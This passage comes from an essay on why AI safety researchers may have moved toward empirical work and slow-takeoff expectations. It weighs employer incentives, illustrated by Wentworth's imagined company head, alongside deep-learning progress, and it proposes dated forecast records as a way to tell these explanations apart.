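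Employers may strengthen this effect. In another imaginary example, Wentworth described Sam, a company head who wants to build advanced AI first but also needs a safety strategy. One adviser, Eliezer, thinks safety is very hard and incompatible with a race. The views of another adviser, Paul, leave some room for racing, so the company adopts a simplified version of them. The names almost certainly refer to real people. The story is speculation, but it shows how a company could spread a view among its staff because the view suited its plans.

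The order of events is compatible with this explanation. The balance of spending had changed by 2016. The survey evidence that people in the field were giving less weight to a scenario like the one in *Superintelligence* dates from 2020 and is hard to interpret.

Advances in deep learning might also have caused both the shift toward empirical work and the change in takeoff expectations. They made experiments more useful, and steadily improving systems could have made gradual progress seem more likely, though they didn't persuade Yudkowsky.

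If a 2022 survey found that experimenters expected a slow takeoff and theorists expected a fast one, that result would fit all of these explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would need dated records of individuals' forecasts and projects. People should have changed their forecasts before they changed their work if takeoff expectations drove the shift, and after they started running experiments if that work changed their expectations.
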